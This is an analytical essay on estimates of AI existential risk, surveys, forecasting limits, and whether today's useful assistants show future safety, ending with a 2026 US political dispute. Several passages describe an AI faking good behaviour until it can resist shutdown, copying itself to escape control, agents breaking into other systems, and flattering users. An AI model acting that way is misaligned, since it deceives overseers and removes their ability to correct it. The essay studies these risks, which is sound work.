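In the field, "p(doom)" means a person's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The same paper reports a survey in which many AI experts had had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, so people who are skilled at building models have not necessarily thought carefully about this question.

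In the best-known survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues. They asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
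|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the version of the question, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. In a separate question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at least a 5 per cent chance.

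In the table, the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. It should not be higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no one gave inconsistent answers, but the wording evidently affected the estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a much more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the question included examples of the odds of other unlikely events.

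Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and critics suspect that worried people were more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. Committed activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the 5 per cent figure may still be inaccurate, and some respondents may have used it as a stock figure for something unlikely but possible.

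Other groups give very different answers. When Kestin and Soares asked the audience at their event a similar question, the median answer before the talk was between 40 and 60 per cent. The audience members had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates from a panel of AI experts questioned in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years, a much lower threshold than extinction. The median expert put this chance at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent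 if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

Those figures bear on the argument from usefulness. The experts' risk estimate for the slow scenario, in which AI stays roughly as it is now, was a fifth of their estimate for the rapid scenario, in which systems become much more powerful. Someone who sees little danger in today's assistants may therefore agree with the experts about the slow scenario without having addressed the rapid one.

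Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 survey, about 35 per cent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys used different questions and samples, and both results show preferences about speed rather than estimates of risk.

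The personal estimate that attracted most attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Responding to a colleague's resignation in September, he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His estimate is far more alarming than the survey median of 5 per cent, which had no time limit and included outcomes short of extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data supported the figure and that it made a wild claim seem authoritative. She also restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, much sooner than the decade Hubinger gave.

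Hubinger did not derive the figure from a model that others could check, so Shendruk's main objection is fair. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. That statement deserves more weight than the percentage, because the person in charge of the work is well placed to know whether a plan exists. Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, warned that month of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

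### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard all of these probabilities. Forecasters usually justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for instance, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

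A well-tested theory can sometimes substitute for past cases, as physics does for asteroids. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a reliable model of either. Forecasts therefore rely on the forecaster's own judgment. A good record might be a reason to trust that judgment, but success at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting an AI catastrophe.

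A forecaster's good track record is nearly useless for checking their estimates of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict. One always reports it. The other does too, but never goes below 1 per cent, even for events with a one in a million chance. The second forecaster exaggerates some risks ten-thousandfold, but the two differ so rarely, and the effect on the score is so small when they do, that their scores are almost the same. Telling them apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

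The Forecasting Research Institute's late-2022 tournament, mentioned earlier, shows how much informed people still disagree. The median estimate among its AI experts was a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among its "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, it was 0.38 per cent. The two groups had months to persuade each other and could earn money by doing so, yet few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasts mostly reflect the beliefs people brought with them. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into the field.

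Their case against treating any of these figures as a measurement is convincing, but it does not show that the risk is small. Without a reference class or a theory, there is no basis for 0.01 per cent either. Grace argues in the AI Impacts reply to critics that every policy is already a bet on a guess about the future. A government that acts as though the chance of catastrophe were zero is in effect using an estimate that nobody has justified. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus adds that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others track who predicts AI progress correctly.

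Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is not equal. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject limits on AI development. This principle is coherent, but whether it should apply when the possible harm is irreversible and falls on everyone is a question of values that better forecasting could not settle. They also say that restricting development would probably increase existential risk, but that is itself a forecast about AI catastrophe, so it faces the same objections as the forecasts they criticise.

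The reply has limits too, because a warning needs some positive support to justify action, not just the absence of a disproof. Nobody can measure the probability of an alien invasion, and governments are right not to prepare for one. The warning about AI has some support, since companies are openly trying to build the systems in question, capabilities are rising, and tests have found some of the predicted faults. This is enough to distinguish it from a warning about an alien invasion, but not to tell whether the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

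### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before they have better evidence, because AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to a serious danger.

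Evidence about the risks of AI goes out of date quickly, because the system that researchers tested last year is no longer the one that matters. This is less of a problem with asteroids, which hit the Earth at much the same rate while astronomers improve their surveys. The choice between acting on incomplete evidence and waiting for more is hardest when the risk is extinction, because conclusive proof would arrive too late for anyone to use.

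The dilemma alone does not favour acting early or waiting. People who think regulation is hard to reverse will worry more about acting early, while those who think a catastrophe could come without warning will worry more about waiting. Some risks from AI are also more uncertain than others. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence for harms such as AI-generated fakes, but had to rely more on theory, modelling and laboratory studies for dangers from future capabilities.

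Developers have already had to act without proof. In 2025, several tested new models and could neither prove nor rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. They released the models with additional safeguards, which let people keep most of the benefits while limiting the possible harm.

Some developers have turned this approach into a rule, promising to add specific protections if a model shows specific dangerous abilities. Such a rule doesn't require agreement on the probability of catastrophe, but it works only if tests reveal the abilities in time. Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards, and AISI's results suggest that monitoring models in use is also becoming harder.

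## Does present usefulness show that AI is safe?

People who argue from usefulness rarely set out their reasoning in full. It needs three premises:

1. Today's AI assistants are useful and mostly do what people want.
2. If that is true, later AI systems are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
3. If a catastrophe is very unlikely, people can set aside warnings about it.

Anyone who accepts all three claims must also accept that people can set the warnings aside. The claim about today's assistants is broadly true. Some agents have broken rules and done damage, but most conversations with assistants end without trouble. Whether the claim about setting warnings aside holds depends on how unlikely the catastrophe is. A one in a thousand chance counts as very unlikely in everyday life, but few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

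Most of the disagreement is about whether today's assistants give us reason to think later systems will be safe. Some people defend this inference by saying that a good record predicts more good behaviour. Others defend it by saying that customers will pay only for AI that does as they ask, that AI spreads slowly enough for people to correct mistakes, or that it is too clumsy to be dangerous. These arguments rely on different evidence, so refuting one does not necessarily refute the others.

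### Whether good behaviour will continue

We trust a bridge that has carried cars for thirty years and a cashier who has handled money honestly for ten. AI assistants have had billions of conversations, so it seems reasonable to expect the next models to behave much like the last ones.

If a model has done a task well a million times, it will probably do it well again tomorrow. Its record is also some evidence of how a slightly better model built the same way will behave, because developers reuse their methods and fix faults that users report.

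Present usefulness is much weaker evidence about the safety of a system that differs a lot from the ones people have used. A bridge that has carried cars for thirty years may not be able to hold a train. Later systems will probably be more capable, and they will also have more opportunity to do harm. An assistant that answers a question about a rash can give bad advice, but the person still decides what to do. If a hospital lets the same model order drugs, the same mistake could injure someone before anyone notices.

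The abilities that make a system useful can also make it dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. A criminal who wants an employee's password might ask a model to summarise the person's public posts and then write a friendly, persuasive email. Marketing staff ask for the same things every day, and the model cannot distinguish the two. Making a model better at the marketing task therefore also makes it better at the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

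Good behaviour could also mislead us if a system had a reason to fake it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In this scenario, a weak AI cooperates until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, then pursues the goals it had all along. Similarly, an embezzler may keep perfect accounts for years as part of a plan to steal the money after gaining sole control of it.

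The Alignment Forum's page *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons why the same goal could produce opposite behaviour at different levels of ability. A weak agent gets more of what it wants by cooperating and trading with others, whereas a strong one may be able to take it by force. A weak agent also can't prevent its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals, so it has a reason to appear friendly until it can stop them.

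Bostrom imagined how experience could mislead people about AI safety. Early driverless vehicles and robots cause accidents, and smarter versions cause fewer, so engineers and the public conclude that smarter AI is safer. This is true for years. Then developers test a much more capable system in isolation, and it behaves perfectly because it can predict what they hope to see. They release it because smarter systems have been safer so far, but that pattern no longer holds.

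For this to happen, a system would need a lasting goal that its developers did not intend. It would also need to understand its situation, plan far ahead and consistently hide the plan. Today's assistants show little sign of doing all of this, although developers have seen parts of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers test for it, can examine the inside of a model, as no employer can with a cashier, and can use AI to help detect it. If these checks fail, defences outside the model, such as limits on what it can access, may still stop the system.

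In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan added evidence from that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other systems. The misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. If AI gets better at deception gradually, clumsy deceivers should appear before skilled ones and give people some warning.

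This is a good reply to the idea that betrayal would come without any warning. But investigators find the misbehaviour that leaves traces, so they will tend to catch clumsy agents even if others have hidden more successfully. A warning also helps only if developers remove the cause. If they just train a model until it stops failing the test, they may have taught it to recognise the test.

### Whether the market rewards alignment

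A company whose AI agent deletes customers' files will soon lose those customers. Developers therefore profit from making their systems do what buyers ask, and some people expect competition to solve much of the alignment problem. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main reason organisations keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They still want regulation to fill the gaps.

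Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their example. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety, while Cruise and Uber took more risks. Cruise lost its licence and was about to close when the essay appeared, and Uber had sold its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped to cause Waymo's success. That is plausible, but four companies are a small sample. Cruise also fell behind partly because officials revoked its licence, so its failure is as much evidence that regulation penalises unsafe companies as that the market does.

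Buyers punish harms that they notice and suffer themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* lists industries where this was not enough to keep companies safe, including US clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. Companies in those industries competed by neglecting safety, because workers and the public bore much of the harm and customers could not easily tell a safe firm from a dangerous one. This ended when regulators made the companies bear the cost themselves.

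AI can create the same problem. A firm that buys a very capable programming agent benefits from its skill. If a criminal uses the same model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients are harmed. The developer's reputation may suffer somewhat, but only if someone can trace the attack to its model. Narayanan and Kapoor think some uses of AI will be more like cars and others more like social media. They point out that people can usually trace a car crash to its cause, whereas researchers still argue about what social media's recommendation systems have done to society.

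The gap between a developer's own losses and the total harm would be largest if its AI caused human extinction. The developer can't lose more than everything it owns, and nobody would be left to sue it. It might still act carefully because its staff want to live, but that motive does not come from customers.

Customers may also reward the wrong behaviour. Some assistants flatter their users and agree with them too readily, and in the worst cases have reinforced users' delusions. Many people enjoy being agreed with, so a company that measures satisfaction may train its model to agree more. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, which suggests that even experts can be satisfied with a tool that is not doing what they want.

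The market has the least influence before a product goes on sale. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so they were not working for a customer. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to dangers during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. Liability should help when the damage is small enough for the company to pay and the victim can prove who caused it.

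### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They consider AI important but call it "normal" because they think people can and should remain in control of it as a tool, and can do so without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their main argument does not depend on companies being careful or assistants being pleasant.

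Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms decide whether to adopt them, and society slowly reorganises around them. Each step has its own speed limits. They think both benefits and risks come mainly from the later steps, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause a sudden change in the world.

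The later steps can be slow, as they were with electric motors. Motors had little effect on productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

People adopt AI even more slowly when mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether someone is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of the software used decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor had little need for it.

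This caution is the basis of their case against the fear that AI will misread a command and destroy the world. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores the traffic and steals them. The owner would switch it off, and the maker would redesign it. Nobody would have put it in charge of a factory, because organisations hand important decisions to a system only after it has done well at less important ones. On this view, years of useful service are some evidence of safety, because they are the results of the early, easy tests.

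Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish control from alignment. A bank does not need to know that every cashier is honest, because it limits what each can do alone and audits the accounts. Operators can likewise give an AI system only the access it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic stops. The system would then be safe enough even if nobody could prove that the model had the right goals.

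#### How fast AI is spreading

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to advance much faster, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They accept that some institutions will adopt AI slowly but think the boldest users will determine how quickly it changes the world. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool while its doctors use ChatGPT on their own phones. They cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

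In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures show how many people have tried AI, not how much they rely on it. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as typing up dictated notes. About 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys used different questions, so both may be accurate. They don't make clear how often doctors act on an AI's advice without checking it, which matters most for safety.

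The argument about extinction depends less on doctors and lawyers than on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, the groups on which the AI Futures Project's forecast mostly depends. A laboratory has expert staff and no regulator to satisfy, so it can use its newest model on the day training finishes. If that model speeds up the laboratory's research, its successors could become far more capable while most companies are still deciding how to use chatbots. Armed forces may also adopt AI quickly if they fear that an enemy will do so first. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay, so their argument provides no reassurance about it.

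They reply that better AI research would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials, laws and the time people take to change how they work. But they acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. This exception is important because many of those who warn of catastrophe expect such a discontinuity.

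Nobody knows whether AI will become able to improve itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and have started an organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement. In its first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and his colleagues see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks with answers that a computer can check, where AI has improved very fast. OpenAI's agents already complete many of the smaller tasks in its research, but it is unclear whether the open-ended work will delay self-improvement for years or only for months.

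#### Attackers do not have to wait

Slow adoption gives no protection against people who want to do harm. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker does not need to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. A gang can use AI to break into a power company without first retraining a workforce or consulting a regulator.

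Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about attacks therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years and have been free to download, but defenders learned to use them first on their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to extend such protection to schools, hospitals and power grids, and to improve the screening of synthetic biology orders. They call this "resilience" and prefer it to restricting models, partly because freely available models were only months behind the best ones.

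They do not think it will happen automatically. They describe governments' record on resilience as underwhelming, and in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected part of the defences against AI. If they are right about everything, people have time to make AI safe, but only if they do a great deal of work, most of which is not yet done. That is a case against panic and some kinds of regulation, but it gives little support for ignoring the warnings because ChatGPT is helpful.

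### Whether people could step in

Optimists often add that people would have several chances to prevent a catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent and all-powerful computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested that people would notice if an AI were trying to kill everyone and would turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt thought that AI did pose an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

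Swoboda and colleagues combine such remarks into what they call the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. People can decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. If they build one, they can keep control of the electricity and chips it needs, avoid automating the entire economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down if it becomes a threat. A catastrophe would require people to fail at all five checkpoints.

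Five checkpoints are more reassuring than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 3 per cent. If a single cause, such as an AI that is extremely good at deception, would defeat all five, the chance is still 50 per cent.

Swoboda and colleagues think a single cause could defeat the four checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. By definition, such a system would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It might earn money by trading, hack into a weapons facility, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. Power grids and banks might also come to depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would itself cause a disaster.

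This objection assumes that the system already has all of these abilities when people first need to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it ever would. They think the danger comes from power, which depends on what a system can access, and that people using AI tools will keep up with AI alone in most areas. They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because researchers can test them. If AI did become much better than any human at persuasion, it would be harder to rely on a person to limit its access.

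Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the first checkpoint, deciding not to build the system. People would have to recognise that they are about to create something dangerous and then agree to stop, and both could be hard. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months, but none did.

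The failure of that pause is some evidence that companies will not stop voluntarily, but they had seen fewer signs of danger then. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction to the break-ins of 2026 as fierce, even though the harm was small, so future warnings might have more effect than the letter did. Checkpoints would let people prevent a catastrophe, but people might not use them. They need a reason to stop at a checkpoint, so anyone who uses this argument to dismiss the warnings is relying on others to take them seriously.

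### Whether AI is too clumsy to be dangerous

Some people dismiss the danger because AI does not impress them. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, reports that Kaplan considers the fear of AI wiping out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". But Kaplan also says that agents are different from chatbots, and he worries about cybersecurity.

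An assistant's clumsiness is good evidence that this assistant could not take over the world, but it is weak evidence about later systems unless there is also reason to think progress is about to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor reject clumsiness as support for their own conclusion. Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in 2025 disappointed many users, but they wrote in the guide that the disappointment was no reason to agree with them. They expect AI to change society slowly even if the technology improves fast, so their view is neither supported by a weak product nor refuted by a breakthrough.

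Everyday use is also a poor guide to what AI can already do. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. Most people were therefore judging AI by its weaker versions. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a model can fail at an errand that a child could manage and still find software flaws that experts have missed. An attacker could use such a model despite its failures at everyday tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that they underplayed this unevenness and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity.

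It is hard to argue both that AI is too weak to be dangerous and that slowing it down would cost humanity a fortune. An AI that could cure cancer or do the work of a whole research department would have to plan long projects, run experiments and act for weeks with little supervision, which are the abilities the warnings are about. Today's limitations are temporary if such systems are coming, and halting development would sacrifice much less if they are not.

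The conflict is less sharp for benefits that people already receive. A washing machine is valuable and harmless, and a tool worth about $11 a month to the typical user could easily be both. So someone can consistently hold that AI is a useful product, that it will stay much as it is, and that nobody needs to fear it. But that person can't also cite the huge gains that Andreessen and the AI companies promise.

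Limited ability also weakens the argument that AI assistants are safe because they have done little harm so far. If they have done little harm because they could not do much, their record is poor evidence of how they would behave if they could.

### How much a good record should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the record should matter. Let D be the claim that AI is dangerous, meaning that later systems built by current methods would cause a catastrophe. Let R be the record of several years of useful and mostly harmless service. Then

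P(D given R) = P(R given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(R given D) × P(D) + P(R given not D) × P(not D)]

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous. They also think that AI's record of usefulness so far had a probability of 0.95 if AI is safe and 0.8 if it is dangerous. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of danger given the record is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.935, or about 8.6 per cent. The drop from 10 per cent is too small to be a good reason to stop worrying.

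The result changes if the good record would have been surprising in a dangerous world.

| Probability of the record if AI is safe | Probability of the record if AI is dangerous | Chance of danger after seeing the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 8.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 2.3% |

Each new harmless model makes the record more convincing only if it is a fresh test that a dangerous technology might fail. In that case, repeating the calculation in the middle row ten times would lower the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. But if the danger begins at a level of ability that no system has yet reached, the tenth harmless model adds almost nothing to what people learned from the first.

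People who accept the same record can therefore disagree about how much it shows, because they disagree about what the danger view predicts for the present. Someone who expects a treacherous turn would expect good behaviour now, as in the top row. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable should be somewhere near the middle row. The bottom row fits the older fear that AI would take instructions too literally, as in the story of King Midas. On that view, it should have been surprising that assistants have usually understood what people mean for years, so the record has weakened that reason for worry much more than the others.

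Bayes' rule also implies that if bad behaviour by an AI system should raise our estimate of the danger, its absence should lower that estimate at least slightly. People who cite the break-ins of 2026 as a warning therefore have to accept that a year without any would have been mildly reassuring. The same rule requires people who cite years of helpful service as evidence of safety to count the break-ins as evidence of danger.

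People can easily claim after the fact that their theory predicted whatever happened, so neither side can settle the matter by choosing a probability that suits it. A fairer test is to look at what people who feared catastrophe predicted before the assistants arrived.

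## Failed predictions and suspect motives: the dispute of September 2026

People who warn about AI have been wrong before, and many of the best known work for companies that sell it. Either fact can seem like a reason to ignore their warnings without examining the technology. Both arguments were common in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation started a dispute that soon involved the heads of the leading laboratories and the president of the United States.

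### From a resignation to the White House

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he denied that this was marketing. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

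The posts had 142 million views within two days, according to Axios. Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed, but he did not report any particular wrongdoing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Coxon feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight.

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger agreed publicly the next day, in the post that gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had long argued for beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. President Trump disagreed, telling reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction but did worry about losing the race (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves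 off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He put the US lead over China at about a year.

Two days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

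Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, a French commentary on the essay, Puel (2026) noted that in January Amodei had thought a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Puel also considered the steps Anthropic was taking alone modest.

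Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the proposal that weekend, writing that pacing would be worth its cost and that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. He had taken a similar position on 3 September, before Coxon resigned. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* reported him as saying that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress on alignment would probably determine OpenAI's pace. Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) also reported that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government.

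Trump answered on Monday 14 September in a series of social media posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and the efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was giving an interview on stage in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and they agreed there was too much alarm about AI.

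David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). He and his podcast co-hosts had also suggested that the latest outcry was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming elections and with the threat that freely available models posed to the big laboratories.

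Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At its launch on 29 September, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It leaves room for federal legislation later (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

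The first deadlines came later. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies have promised to meet these dates but are not legally required to. The Accord does not show that Trump had changed his mind about extinction, because audits are also useful against smaller failures and may reassure customers.

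### What the benefits argument rested on

The usefulness of AI assistants played little part in Trump's case. Basu attributes Trump's enthusiasm to a race with China that the United States is winning, the construction of data centres, chip factories and power plants, and a booming stock market. Share prices slipped on the morning of 14 September because slower development could reduce demand for chips and building materials, a reason that doesn't depend on whether assistants help their users.

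Growth, share prices and the race are reasons not to slow down, but they are not evidence that AI is safe. The argument about China depends on AI becoming extremely powerful, since otherwise losing the race would not put a country in what Trump called "a very bad position". Someone can believe that AI will be both powerful and easy to control, but they need a separate argument that it will be easy to control. Trump offered little beyond his own presence in office. Coxon and Altman, by contrast, treated the race as one cause of the danger, because it gives companies a reason to neglect precautions.

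The size of the US lead matters to both sides. Amodei thought an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If Trump was right that the lead was about a year, the United States could not take two extra years on its own without falling behind. Either China would have to slow down too, which is why Amodei included international agreement in his plan, or the US government would have to accept losing its lead. Some people who share Amodei's fears will therefore oppose his plan because they doubt that China would comply.

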